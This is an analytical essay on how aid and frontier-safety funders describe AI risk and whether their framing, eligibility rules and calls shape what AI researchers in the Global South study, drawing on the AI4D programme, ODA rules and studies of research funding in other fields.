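# How funders' framings shape which AI risks are studied outside the major AI hubs

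## Who pays for AI research outside the major hubs, and what they mean by risk

Companies build the most capable AI models in a few places, chiefly the San Francisco Bay Area, London and the leading Chinese cities, and most research on the safety of those models happens there too. Elsewhere, money for AI research often comes from abroad. In the Global South (the low- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America), aid agencies and foundations fund much of the work on AI policy as a way to advance development. A smaller set of funders pays for work on severe risks from the most capable systems. The two groups describe the problem of AI differently, which raises the question of whether a funder's description affects what researchers in these countries study.

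The British government used both descriptions on the same day, 1 November 2023. That morning it opened the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where governments, companies and researchers met to discuss the most capable models. In its introduction to the summit, the government singled out the risks of misuse, such as someone getting help from AI with a biological or cyber attack, and of losing control over advanced systems. Its programme for delegates had a roundtable on each of these risks and another on sudden leaps in capability.

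On the same day, ministers announced £38 million for AI in Africa. The money was Britain's contribution to an £80 million collaboration with Canada, the United States, the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation and African partners, which would pay for "safe and responsible AI projects", according to the press release *UK unites with global partners to accelerate development using AI* (2023). Britain wanted to bring the benefits of AI to the 700 million people who speak 46 African languages, create or enlarge at least eight responsible AI laboratories at African universities, help at least ten countries write regulation, and make five or more African countries influential in the global debate about AI. None of these goals concerned biological attacks, cyber attacks or loss of control, though a regulatory framework for "responsible, equitable and safe AI" could in principle cover all three.

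A press release is weak evidence, and the summit covered a wider range of risks than its introduction suggests. The UK government (2023) had prepared a discussion paper for delegates that dealt with social harms as well as misuse and loss of control. According to the chair's account, issued by the UK government, participants found misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability particularly pressing but also talked at length about wider effects on society. Still, the government knew about both the summit's risks and the African programme's, and assigned them to different budgets. The foreign secretary, James Cleverly, praised the summit and the programme in the same sentence, so ignorance can't explain why their lists of concerns differed.

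### AI safety, responsible AI and the word "safe"

AI safety is research and policy that aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Frontier-risk research is the part of it that deals with severe harm from the most capable models. This includes help with biological or cyber attacks, and loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. In *What does the future of AI look like?*, Matt Clifford, one of the summit's organisers, defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, so the models that count as frontier change as the technology advances.

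Development programmes mostly use the term "responsible AI" instead. The definition backed by the most money here comes from Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a public body that funds research in developing countries. IDRC's *Artificial Intelligence for Development* defines responsible AI as the practice of designing, developing and deploying systems that are "safe, inclusive, rights-based and sustainable". Alongside this definition, IDRC lists the dangers of structural inequality and bias, gender imbalance, lost jobs and oppressive government surveillance. Research on such effects of AI in use, and on labour, language coverage and access, can be called rights-and-inclusion research.

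The harms a funder has in mind are a better guide to its approach than how often it uses the word "safe". "Safe" is the first adjective in IDRC's definition, and IDRC's *Combatting inequality with safe, responsible AI in the Indo-Pacific region*, an announcement of new funding for Asia, gives the example of SafeHER, an app that aims to make public transport in the Philippines safer for women. Research groups use the term too, and the African Hub on AI Safety has it in its name. *AI for Development* (2025), a yearly review by Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO), lists human rights violations and greater social and gender inequality for marginalised people as examples of the harms that good AI policy should minimise.

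Both groups of funders mention cyber attacks in their documents, as well as the general idea of bad actors with better tools. They differ most clearly on loss of control, which doesn't appear in any of the development documents quoted so far.

A development funder is an aid agency or foundation that pays for AI work to advance development. Examples include IDRC, FCDO, the Gates Foundation, the German aid agency GIZ and the German development ministry, BMZ. A frontier-safety funder, such as Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) or the Astralis Foundation, has the stated aim of reducing severe risks from the most capable AI. A single state can act in both roles, as Britain did at Bletchley.

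The development funders FCDO, IDRC, BMZ and the Gates Foundation have also met regularly since 2023 as the AI4D Funders Collaborative. The US aid agency USAID was a member until the US government restructured the agency. FCDO describes the members' common vision as combating inequality through responsible AI. Members have begun to spend jointly, including £8 million from the British programme and the Gates Foundation for a hub on African languages. Coordination reduces duplicated effort, but it probably also means that an applicant whom one member turns down will find that the next describes the problem in much the same way.

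### How AI4D began and grew

This collaboration centres on the Artificial Intelligence for Development (AI4D) programme. AI4D's own timeline begins with *Artificial intelligence and human development* (Smith and Neupane, 2018), a white paper that IDRC published in April 2018 with partial funding from DFID, then Britain's aid department. The paper proposes a research agenda for AI in the Global South and covers only "short- to medium-term risks". It discusses five: bias, decisions that nobody can explain, surveillance and loss of privacy, targeted misinformation, and jobs lost to automation.

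Smith and Neupane explain in an endnote why they left out the longer term. They cite a 2016 expert panel that found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind, and add a joke about a video game whose computer-controlled characters had invented super weapons. This was an ordinary view in 2018. They did address malicious use, warning that AI would probably make cyber attacks cheaper and so widen the range of both attackers and targets.

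Smith and Neupane's method probably mattered more than the endnote. They predicted the future of AI in poorer countries by extrapolating from computers, the internet, mobile phones, big data and blockchain. Each had arrived with great promises, but its benefits had spread unevenly, so they identified inequality as the central danger of AI too. None of those technologies had raised a comparable risk of loss of control, so extrapolating from them was very unlikely to identify it. In another endnote, they acknowledged that their view was "heavily influenced by our position in a Global North research funding institution".

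IDRC still warns of inequality and bias, gender imbalances and threatened jobs in nearly the same words as the 2018 white paper. However, it has replaced the open-ended last item, "other unknown risks and unintended consequences", with government surveillance. Other proposals from the white paper have also lasted: funding for centres of excellence in the South, research conducted by local people, and regular surveys of national AI policies. These surveys resemble the later Global Index on Responsible AI, which scores countries on their governance.

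In 2020, IDRC and the Swedish aid agency, Sida, launched AI4D Africa with CAD 20 million over five years for policy research hubs, university laboratories and local applications. Separate funds provided CAD 8 million for work on Covid-19 in 2021, then CAD 15 million for global health and CAD 3 million for the Index in 2022. The partnership that Britain announced at Bletchley combined most of this work. It formally began in April 2024, and at the G7 summit in Italy that June, Britain and Canada extended it to poorer countries in Asia and the Pacific. By IDRC's count, another CAD 34.7 million from Britain and CAD 6.9 million from IDRC itself brought the total to CAD 100 million.

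The two British announcements, of £38 million and £20 million, add up to £58 million, but FCDO puts its share of the current phase at £53 million out of £63.6 million, or five sixths. Canadians designed the programme and Sweden initially helped to pay for it, but it now depends mainly on the British aid budget.

The British government has cut aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income. In *FCDO Promises to Halve the Digital Divide. Where Is the Money?*, a post on a blog about technology in aid, Vota (2026) examined the British accounts after that cut. The priorities that FCDO published in July 2026 are humanitarian relief, health, and climate and nature, with economic development beneath them. They do not include digital technology. The only digital line Vota found in the spending plans is £70 million over three years. AI4D still runs until March 2029, and if its money comes out of that line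 (FCDO has not said), it takes up roughly half. As other digital aid shrinks, AI4D's idea of what matters about AI may therefore carry more weight than it did in 2020.

Newer British programmes have a similar focus. The UK government has joined IDRC and Community Jameel, a philanthropic science funder, in a £2.75 million evidence alliance, which it presented as support for "responsible and inclusive" AI in Africa. The stated aim in FCDO's *Launching AI for development science breakthroughs* is to use AI to speed up scientific discovery for the benefit of people and communities.

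### What the aid rule makes easy and hard to fund

Aid accounting partly explains this vocabulary. Governments report their aid as official development assistance (ODA), and nearly every target for aid spending uses that measure. The OECD's *Official development assistance* gives the definition, which the rich countries' Development Assistance Committee first adopted in 1969. To qualify, each payment must have the economic development and welfare of developing countries as its main objective, and it must be a grant or a loan on generous terms. Under the OECD's *Draft updated Converged Statistical Reporting Directives for the Creditor Reporting System (CRS)* (2026), public money that fails either requirement is generally recorded under "other official flows" and does not count toward a donor's aid total.

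The wording is stricter for research. The British Academy's *ODA guidance document* quotes the OECD's rule that only research "directly and primarily relevant to the problems of developing countries" counts as ODA. The standard examples are research on tropical diseases and on crops for local conditions. The subject of the research matters far more than its location, so work done in an Oxford laboratory can qualify. The OECD (2016) likewise counts research at international agencies' headquarters if staff devote it specifically to developing countries' problems.

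UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, has built the principle into its application process. Under its guidance *Applying for official development assistance (ODA) funding* (last updated in June 2026), applicants should state which eligible countries will benefit directly, how the proposal is "directly and primarily relevant" to those countries' challenges, and how the results will promote development and welfare there. Officials check these answers first and may reject a proposal before any scientist reviews it. British policy can also restrict applications by location. Institutions in India can no longer lead ODA applications, and UKRI does not support aid-funded research that takes place in China.

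A university in Kampala might, for example, submit two proposals. The first would test whether an AI tool misreads scans from Ugandan patients because its makers trained it on European ones. The country, the problem and the beneficiaries are all clear, so the funding form would be easy to fill in. The second would study whether advanced models can learn to resist correction by the people who oversee them. Ugandans would benefit from an answer in much the same way as Canadians or Japanese people would, so the applicant could honestly call the project relevant to Uganda but would struggle to call it primarily relevant.

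Economists call a benefit of this kind a public good. The OECD's *ODA* (2024), an explainer for general readers, acknowledges that contributions to international public goods have been "invisible" in development finance statistics. A newer measure, Total Official Support for Sustainable Development, includes them, but it supplements official development assistance (ODA) and does not replace it.

The rule still allows frontier-risk research. UKRI also accepts projects that strengthen research capacity in poorer countries, so there is a case for funding a scheme to train Ugandan specialists in AI safety. There may also be a case for studying AI-aided attacks on a country's mobile-money system, or its readiness for an engineered disease. But while rights-and-inclusion research usually has an obvious link to development, someone who wants to work on loss of control has to put extra effort into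 arguing for that link, and an official has to accept it.

The rule does not bind all funders equally. The Gates Foundation spends private money and has no aid target to meet. Under the Parliament of Canada's *Official Development Assistance Accountability Act* (2008), a minister may provide aid, other than emergency relief, only after judging that it reduces poverty, takes account of the perspectives of the poor and is consistent with human rights standards. Responsible AI fits these tests very well, but the Act expressly leaves IDRC's activities unrestricted. The tests therefore did not force the white paper's choice of risks in 2018, although the OECD's definition still applies to whatever Canada reports as aid. The choice more likely arose because people who work in development funding care about development and see AI in those terms. The British contribution has since added the accounting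 constraint to that existing preference.

### Three claims about funders and research

The claim that funders shape the AI research agenda in the Global South can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that development funders and frontier-safety funders describe the risks of AI differently. A funder's framing is its description of the problem, which marks some questions as fundable and leaves others out. Published documents can settle whether these descriptions differ. The documents above already support the claim for loss of control, but much less for cyber attacks or for the word "safe".

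A stronger claim is that grants and publications match funders' wording, so that money for responsible AI produces mostly rights-and-inclusion research. Testing this means reading what grantees did as well as what they called it, because researchers who need money learn a funder's preferred words, and some will relabel unchanged work to match. A software security specialist might present the same project as "responsible AI" to IDRC and as "AI safety" to Coefficient Giving. Anyone who classified the grants by title would then find a difference between the two portfolios that did not exist.

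The strongest claim is that funders steer research, meaning that their framing leads researchers to study something they would not otherwise have studied. Even a perfect match between funders' wording and researchers' output would not prove this, because funders may pick people who already work on bias or surveillance. Researchers in Nairobi or Dhaka may put those subjects first because the harms already affect people around them, and some frontier-risk research requires computing power and access to models that few universities have. Researchers can also influence funders. FCDO reports that AI4D has developed in response to insights from its local partners, in which case some of the funders' language may have come from researchers.

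No published study appears to have isolated funders' causal effect on what AI researchers study. The most useful evidence would come from researchers who stayed in the same post while their funding changed, or from applicants who narrowly missed a grant and then chose their next subject without it.

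## How funding can change what researchers study: theory and evidence from other fields

Economists and sociologists of science have made comparisons of this kind in medicine, physics and engineering. Some followed scientists through the start and end of a grant, while others tracked applicants whom a funder had turned down. They mostly found that it is hard to get established scientists to change topics, and that those who do change tend to return to their old ones. But they studied scientists in rich countries, where someone who dislikes one funder's topics can usually apply to another.

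### How a funder can affect the choice of topic

Eligibility rules exclude some researchers, and with them some topics, before anyone writes a proposal. If a call is open only to policy institutes with a government partner, a computer science department that wants to experiment on advanced models cannot apply. A call that requires experience with such models would instead favor technical groups, and would probably exclude most universities outside the major hubs.

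The wording of the call then affects everyone who can apply. Someone who reads a call for "inclusive AI in public services" will guess what the reviewers hope to see. She may propose a project she would not otherwise have considered, reword her existing project, or skip the call. The wording can also affect applicants who are rejected. They have spent weeks reading for the application, often with new collaborators, and may go ahead with a smaller version of the plan.

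Reviewers choose among the proposals they receive, and they might mark one down only because they find it hard to judge. For example, a panel of human rights lawyers and development economists can judge an audit of a biased welfare algorithm with some confidence, but would find it harder to judge an experiment on whether AI models resist correction.

After the award, the funder asks for reports. Aid programmes usually have a results framework, a list of outcomes and indicators by which the donor judges success. Britain wanted its African programme to help at least ten countries write regulation, so a grantee has a reason to spend the last months of a project on a policy brief for a ministry. When writing the next proposal, the grantee will also remember which results counted.

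Funders also pay for training posts, which may be their most lasting influence on what researchers study. A student who joins a responsible AI laboratory will probably write a thesis on the laboratory's subject, then teach it, and eventually review proposals about it. This influence hardly shows up in data on changes of topic, because the student starts on the funded topic rather than switching to it.

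Lastly, funders pay for conferences, networks and travel. Researchers find co-authors and learn what their colleagues and visiting officials consider important at these events. Even researchers without a grant can pick up a topic this way.

A funder can do all this without suppressing any finding or intending to narrow the field, although tobacco companies did intend to narrow theirs. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), which compares technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's, describes how tobacco companies moved money from research on the health effects of tobacco to the basic science of cancer. A biologist could use that money to do honest work on tumours without studying the health effects of cigarettes. Development funders have no comparable reason to fear research on loss of control, so the tobacco case is evidence of how funding can steer research, not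 of anyone's motives in AI.

### Why research might match a funder's wording anyway

Researchers' work can match a funder's wording even if the funder did not change what they study. They may already have preferred those topics, or the funder may have chosen groups whose work already fitted. Researchers may also have lacked the computing power or model access to study frontier risks, or they may have relabelled their work to match the funder's wording.

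Governments may also have asked for the work. A ministry drafting an AI strategy wants advice on data protection, jobs and local languages. If both the funder and the researcher are responding to that request, the funder's wording and the researcher's topic would match because they have a common cause.

These explanations have very different practical consequences. If researchers prefer rights-and-inclusion research, a frontier-safety funder that opens a call for proposals in Nairobi will attract few serious applicants. If access is the obstacle, computing credits would help more than a new call. If relabelling is common, the gap in frontier-risk research is smaller than it looks.

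The conditions behind these explanations can also result from earlier steering. A university may lack computing power in 2026 because funders paid for policy hubs rather than machines in 2020, and a researcher's sincere preference for studying surveillance may have begun with a scholarship. So a study covering three years could find no steering even if funders had shaped research over fifteen.

### What it costs to move a scientist

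*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) gives the most careful estimate of how much funding changes what scientists study. It examines applicants to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States. Most applicants propose their own topics in large open competitions, but the NIH also issues requests for applications, which set aside money for a subject the agency has chosen.

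NIH staff told Myers that they use these calls to fill "portfolio gaps", meaning areas of science where the agency has no active grants. Members of Congress also regularly request research on particular diseases, and the staff usually combine these requests into broader calls. After the Zika outbreak, for instance, the request for a vaccine appeared in a call about many dangerous pathogens.

Myers treated each funding call as a market that a scientist can enter or ignore. The scientist weighs the money offered against the difficulty of changing direction. An algorithm scored how closely each scientist's past publications resembled the aims of each call, giving more weight to shared topics that were rare. Using more than 20 million pairs of scientists and calls, Myers then estimated how the probability of applying depended on this similarity and on the amount of money offered. Scientists applied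 in about five of every 10,000 pairs.

Myers wanted to estimate the rate at which scientists trade money against familiarity, (∂V/∂p) / (∂V/∂s), where V is the value of entering a call, p is the money available and s is the similarity. A generous call attracts rivals, and a scientist who expects many rivals may stay away, so Myers estimated how much competition each scientist would have expected and held that constant.

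He found that the NIH would have to offer about four times as much money to shift a scientist's research direction by one standard deviation of similarity. In the abstract of an earlier version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), he put the cost at an extra $1 million a year and called the change of direction "qualitatively small".

Myers illustrates how small this change is with a team that has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in the same species would be a next project unusually close to the team's past work. An average next project would be testing a vaccine against the simian relative of HIV, again in rhesus monkeys. Getting the team to take the average project instead of the close one would require the fourfold increase. Moving from algorithmic bias to loss of control is surely a bigger step.

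Money affected whether scientists applied, but similarity mattered far more. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a summary of Myers's results, reports that being in the top percentile of similarity had an effect on applying roughly 100 times larger than being at the 80th percentile. This suggests that the NIH's targeted calls worked mainly by finding scientists who were already close to the subject, which supports selection, at least for established scientists with good alternatives.

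Myers measured who applied, and other studies have looked at what scientists published afterwards. Madsen and Nielsen (2024), in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, matched 10,475 British grant holders in physics, engineering and bioscience. Some had won thematic grants, whose aims the funder proposes, and the rest had proposed their own aims. The thematic group changed its research interests more, but both groups tended to return to their original interests when their funding ended.

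In *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?*, RoRI, a research institute that studies science funding, reports no clear evidence that targeted grants in Norway and Switzerland shifted what researchers studied more than open grants did. Papers that acknowledged a targeted grant had a more distinctive focus, but the focus of the same researchers' wider output shifted only a little. Anyone who judges AI funders by the papers that acknowledge them is therefore likely to overestimate how much those funders changed what researchers study.

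In *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, Mancuso and Broström (2026) studied targeted calls from the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research, comparing winners, rejected applicants and similar scientists who had not applied. Applicants moved towards the topic of the call more than non-applicants did. Winners and losers moved at a similar rate, which complicates the comparison with near-winners.

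Preparing an application may have changed people's plans whether or not they won, or those who applied may already have been moving towards the topic. Mancuso and Broström do not claim to have settled which explanation is right. Either way, a study of AI researchers that compared only winners with narrow losers could find no difference even if the call had moved all of them towards its topic, so it would also need a group of non-applicants.

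### Where there are few other funders

The scientists Myers studied could always apply to open competitions instead, and he treats the value of that option as fixed. The fourfold figure is therefore the price of getting a scientist to choose a call far from their own research when funding closer to it is also available. At many universities in the Global South, that closer funding may not exist, so researchers would be choosing between the distant call and no grant.

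Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a researcher would lose 40 units' worth of effort and expertise by changing topic, and that another funder would give her, on average, 80 units for the work she already does. A new funding call would have to offer more than 120 units for her to switch, so a call offering 100 would fail. If the other funder closed, the threshold would drop to 40 and the same call would succeed, even though she would be just as attached to her old topic.

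Switching topics is probably easier in policy research than in biomedicine, too. Myers notes that single pieces of laboratory equipment in biomedicine routinely cost more than $100,000. A lawyer who moves from data protection to algorithmic bias mostly needs time to read. Technical work on loss of control is much harder to enter because it requires mathematics, programming and computing power. But policy research on frontier risks is nearly as easy to enter as research on bias, so the difficulty of switching would not by itself explain why a policy institute never studies those risks.

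Job security may also matter. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, offered American academics hypothetical grants with randomly varied terms and asked how each grant would change their research strategy. Longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks. A researcher on a one-year contract in Dhaka has less job security than these professors, and would take a considerable risk by choosing a topic that no local funder supports.

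A researcher without a grant, however, often still has a teaching salary and can write about whatever she likes in the time that teaching leaves. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026), a study of what makes publications influential, notes earlier work on how researchers resist pressure to change topic, and suggests that such changes can produce less influential research. Myers is more optimistic, and estimates that targeted grants may more than make up for their extra cost because more productive scientists pursue them.

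The fourfold figure is probably too high for a Kenyan policy institute with one or two possible donors, but it may well be too low for a laboratory that would have to build technical expertise in AI safety from nothing. No comparable estimate seems to exist for either kind of organization.

### Research that nobody does

Studies of switching can only follow research that somebody carried out. Sociologists use the term "undone science" for research that remains unfunded, incomplete or ignored even though social movements or civil society groups think it worth doing (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010, *Undone Science*). The paper describes the result as a "systematic nonproduction of knowledge" and traces it to the relations between states, industries and social movements. A later review, *Undone science and social movements*, adds that when money moves from one field to another, the boundary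 between what is known and unknown also moves.

A research gap counts as undone science only if someone wanted it filled, which keeps the term from covering every conceivable gap. As far as anyone knows, nobody has studied how chatbots affect lighthouse keepers, but that is not undone science unless lighthouse keepers or their union have been asking for such a study.

People with quite different concerns about AI can appeal to this definition. A digital rights group in Manila might complain that no one has audited a face recognition system that the police use. A researcher in Accra might complain that no one has worked out what Ghana should do if a foreign company lost control of a model on which Ghanaian banks depend. Both gaps could meet the definition, but it gives no way to rank them or to tell whether a gap exists because of funders, lack of access or lack of interest.

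Using undone science as evidence about funders requires a record of the demand for the research and of what happened to that demand. A rejected proposal with the reviewers' comments would be good evidence, as would a project that a team abandoned when its grant ended, but a list of successful grants contains neither.

### The Gates Foundation and malaria

Aid-funded research has prompted similar arguments before. In a late 2007 memo to his director general, Arata Kochi, the malaria chief of the World Health Organization (WHO), complained about the Gates Foundation's dominance of malaria research (McNeil 2008, *Gates Foundation's Influence Criticized*, *New York Times*). Kochi wrote that many leading malaria scientists were "locked up in a 'cartel'", with their funding linked to that of others in the group. He argued that each had an interest in protecting the others' work, and that independent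 reviews of proposals were becoming harder to get.

Kochi's main example was a treatment in which infants would receive an older malaria drug with their vaccinations at two, three and nine months. Early studies found about 25% fewer malaria cases, but each dose protected a child for only a month, and resistance to the drug was growing. Kochi said that when WHO raised objections, the foundation and scientists it backed responded with "intense and aggressive opposition".

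Tadataka Yamada, who ran the foundation's global health work, denied that it held scientists captive and said it encouraged outside review. A WHO spokeswoman called the memo the view of one department. She said the agency's policies were set by committees that included people the foundation did not finance. Amir Attaran, a health policy expert in Ottawa, thought Kochi was right and described policy groups with Gates money as prone to groupthink.

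The foundation had spent about $1.2 billion on malaria research since 2000, or roughly $150 million a year, whereas all funders together had spent as little as $84 million a year in the late 1990s. Drug companies had largely left the field. Much of the research that Kochi worried about would therefore probably not have existed without the foundation, and it is hard to say what the scientists who did it would otherwise have studied. The same may be true of AI policy research in countries where development funders pay for most of it.

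A change in the foundation's own goal provides better evidence on framing. In 2007 Bill and Melinda Gates called for the eradication of malaria. According to KFF's *Seattle Times Examines How Gates Foundation's Goal To Eradicate Malaria Is Affecting Research*, a summary of a newspaper report, the foundation then strongly emphasised a vaccine that would stop mosquitoes from spreading the disease. A vaccinated person could still fall ill, but would not infect the mosquitoes that bit them. This vaccine makes much more sense if the problem is that malaria still exists than if it is that a particular child may get malaria. The favoured research changed with the description of the problem, but it remains unclear how many scientists switched topic and how many were already working on transmission.

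The dispute also exposed a problem with counting grants. After David McCoy and colleagues published a critical analysis of the foundation's grants in *The Lancet*, several recipients of large malaria awards objected in a letter, *Global health and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation*. They said that the analysis under-represented recipients in developing countries and ignored subrecipients, the organisations that receive part of a grant from its holder. The signatories had an obvious interest in defending their funder, but their objection had some merit. An editorial in *The Lancet* urged the foundation to invest more in research capacity in poor countries and regretted that the foundation had declined to reply to McCoy.

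### Consultancy at Makerere University

Mahmood Mamdani, a Ugandan political scientist, worried instead that donors' demand for reports was replacing research altogether. He made this argument only about the humanities and social sciences, in *The Importance of Research in a University* (Mamdani, 2011), a talk at the Makerere Institute of Social Research in Kampala, which he had directed since 2010.

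In the 1990s Makerere University began admitting fee-paying students and introduced a market-driven curriculum. Mamdani said the fees broadened its finances, but the commercial turn allowed a "galloping consultancy culture" to develop. Consultants look for answers to problems their clients have defined, whereas Mamdani sees formulating the problem as a researcher's main task. In passages that appear in *African Universities*, a post from New York University's Development Research Institute, he complained that seminars had moved to hotels, where attendees collected travel allowances and daily payments, and that buzzwords had replaced debate.

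Mamdani thought training was a large part of the problem. Makerere had never developed a graduate programme because everyone assumed that future lecturers would get their doctorates overseas. In a University World News interview, also published in Intervention, he recalled telling the appointments board in 2010 that the institute itself had become a consultancy. He built a doctoral programme during his 12 years there.

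*Mamdani was wrong on Makerere researchers*, a reply in the Ugandan newspaper New Vision, rejected this view. It argued that Makerere researchers do define problems for themselves, because their proposals must identify important national or global problems, and that institutional donors such as Sida and the Carnegie Corporation let the university choose the areas they support. But it conceded that consultancy might be prevalent among good researchers in the social sciences and humanities.

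That concession matters here because AI policy research belongs largely to those disciplines. The two accounts may also describe different kinds of funding. Long-term support gives a university room to set its own agenda, which a three-month contract for a report on AI readiness hardly does. If so, the form of a grant could matter as much as the funder's views about risk, and a frontier-safety funder that paid only for short commissioned reports would reproduce the problem Mamdani described.

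### Ten researchers and four grants

An invented example shows why it is hard to tell from the resulting research whether a funder has steered it. A country has ten AI researchers. In a survey, six say they would prefer to study rights and inclusion, and four say they would prefer to study frontier risk. A single funder offers four grants for "responsible AI". Anyone without a grant teaches full time and publishes nothing.

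| What happens | Who wins | Grant titles | Work they do | Winners who changed topic because of the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Four of the six who prefer rights and inclusion | Responsible AI | Rights and inclusion | 0 |
| Steering | The four who prefer frontier risk | Responsible AI | Rights and inclusion | 4 |
| Lack of access | The four who prefer frontier risk | Responsible AI | Rights and inclusion | 0 |
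| Relabelling | The four who prefer frontier risk | Responsible AI | Frontier risk | 0 |

Under selection, the frontier-risk researchers don't apply. Under steering, they write new proposals, win grants because they have the best publication records, and do the research they proposed. Under lack of access, they win grants in the same way, but they have no computing power, so they would have studied bias or surveillance under any funder. Under relabelling, they win grants and continue the research they were already doing.

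An outsider who sees only the grant titles cannot tell these four cases apart. Reading the papers can reveal relabelling, but the other three cases all produce the same four rights-and-inclusion projects. Even the survey of preferences cannot distinguish steering from lack of access, because in both cases people wanted to study frontier risk and didn't.

The selection case also shows that a funder can change a country's research without changing any winner's mind. If the funder had drawn four of the ten names at random and let the winners choose their topics, an average of 2.4 grants would have gone to rights-and-inclusion research and 1.6 to frontier-risk research. Because of the call for responsible AI, no grants went to frontier-risk research. Selection therefore matters as much as steering to anyone who wants to know why the country has no frontier-risk research.

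Distinguishing selection from steering requires publication records from before the grant. If the funder selected researchers who already worked on rights and inclusion, the winners' earlier papers will deal with those topics, whereas steering would show up as a change in what they write about. The records have to start well before the funder announced the call, since the Swedish applicants may already have been moving towards these topics. They should also cover losers and non-applicants. If winners and losers both turn towards the topic after the announcement, and similar non-applicants don't, the call has probably had an effect.

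Detecting relabelling requires comparing methods and data from before and after, and largely ignoring titles and abstracts. First drafts of proposals would also help, particularly if the applicants changed them after talking to the funder.

A funder could test how much access matters by giving researchers computing credits and model access with no condition on topic. If the four then turned to frontier risk, lack of access had been holding them back. If they did so only after a frontier-safety funder opened a call for proposals offering no more money or computing power than the old one, the framing would be the likelier cause.

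Dates help test the claim that governments asked for the work. A ministry's written request supports the claim if it came before the funder's call for proposals. Evidence that unfunded researchers took up the same topic after the request also supports it. A request that the funder's own consultants helped draft would support it much less.

None of these tests would detect a funder's influence on students who have known only that funder's topics. The best way to detect it would be to compare universities that won a responsible AI laboratory with similar ones that narrowly missed out, and count how many of their doctoral graduates study each topic ten years later.

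## What funding calls and programme documents ask for

Most funders publish their calls for proposals, so anyone can read what applicants read before choosing a topic. Calls are good evidence of how funders describe AI risks. They also show which projects a funder's stated criteria would exclude, which matters because a call that excluded nothing could hardly influence what applicants study.

### Thirty-five documents on AI for social good

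In *Funding AI for Good*, Lin, Kawakami and colleagues (2026) carried out what they believe is the first qualitative analysis of how funders describe AI projects with a social purpose. They collected 35 documents that 23 funders published between 2017 and 2025. The 19 calls for proposals and 16 grant announcements together represented about $410 million.

The team found the programmes by searching Google as an applicant might, combining words for a social purpose (such as "equity" or "public health") with words for AI and for money. They kept programmes that addressed a social problem, involved developing, using or evaluating AI, and gave details such as the sum on offer and who could apply. They left out basic and theoretical AI research, which would exclude most technical work on loss of control. The study therefore describes social-good funders but can't compare them with frontier-safety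 funders.

All 23 funders had their headquarters in the Global North, mostly in the United States. Nine of the documents invited applications from Africa, two from Latin America and 14 from anywhere in the world.

Two members of the team first coded three randomly chosen documents separately, then compared notes and decided to focus on four parts of each text: the background, the expected outcomes, the eligibility rules and the support on offer. One of them then coded all 35 documents, and a colleague checked each one. The team arranged the resulting themes along a spectrum from "techno-centric", where funders emphasise what the technology can do, to "balanced", where they give as much weight to understanding the social problem.

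This spectrum came from earlier research on technology projects in poor communities, so the team knew roughly what contrast to look for. They used no fixed codebook and did not measure how often coders agreed, which is normal for their method because it treats coding as interpretation. For most themes, they report only that "some" or "a few" funders wrote in a certain way. The study therefore shows the range of funders' language much better than it shows what is typical.

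Most of the documents dealt with broad problems such as public health or economic development, and only two defined AI. Some funders took AI's benefits for granted. Microsoft, announcing a humanitarian programme, called AI a "game changer" without saying which of the relief agencies' problems it would solve. IDRC and Sida, announcing AI4D Africa, stressed that developing countries should not be "left behind in the AI revolution". The Mozilla Foundation was more careful, noting AI's large carbon footprint and asking whether the technology could help record environmental damage.

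A single funder could appear at both ends of the spectrum. In a call on climate change, IDRC and Sida gave applicants background on droughts and wildfires in Africa and asked what each group of beneficiaries needed. In the same call, they expected teams to find their own money to keep an innovation going afterwards, which Lin and colleagues count as techno-centric.

Many of the programmes asked applicants to launch a new AI system or expand an existing one. Google judged proposals to its AI Impact Challenge on impact, use of AI, feasibility and scalability, which excluded teams that thought a problem needed no AI. Microsoft's AI for Earth programme aimed to "demonstrate" what AI could deliver, so it was a poor fit for studies that might find AI delivers little. The Lacuna Fund, which pays for datasets, also scored applicants on how local communities would maintain and benefit from the data.

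Funders that wanted communities involved usually meant consultation late in the project, after someone else had chosen the problem. Wellcome, a British health research foundation, was one of the exceptions. It required teams for its African mental health prize to include people with experience of mental illness, and gave engagement 10% of the score. But the median project in the sample lasted only 18 months, which leaves little time for a community to change its direction.

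Much of the money was for building AI tools, so these findings do not fit a simple contrast between research on rights and inclusion and research on frontier risks. UNICEF, for instance, suggested that start-ups could use satellite images to map schools and health centres, which is research on neither kind of risk. If social-good funders influence researchers at all, they may draw them towards applications of AI as much as towards any particular set of harms.

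Widder and colleagues (2024) had already read AI funding documents this way, examining the US Department of Defense's grant solicitations for military uses of AI. According to Lin and colleagues' summary, that study found that academic AI research was deeply entangled with military visions of the technology, and that recurring rhetorical devices justified continual increases in funding. Some of the social-good documents likewise presented AI as a transformative force that institutions urgently had to adopt. Military and aid officials want very different things from AI, so this shared rhetoric is probably weak evidence of how a funder views risk.

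Lin and colleagues state that they did not set out to evaluate how the documents led to funded projects and their outcomes, and they recommend that somebody do so. They still argue that the wording of calls influences applicants, but the studies they cite support this less strongly than they suggest. Peng and colleagues (2024) found that the share of promotional words such as "innovative" and "unique" in a proposal was associated with its chance of being funded, but this concerns applicants' language rather than funders'. Smith and colleagues (2023) showed that themes set in calls influenced how researchers collaborated, which is more relevant but isn't evidence about which topics they chose.

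### Four calls compared

Among development funders, IDRC's *Call for concept notes* (2025), issued with FCDO under the AI4D programme, offered up to four grants of up to CAD 1 million each for research on AI's social and economic effects in Africa.

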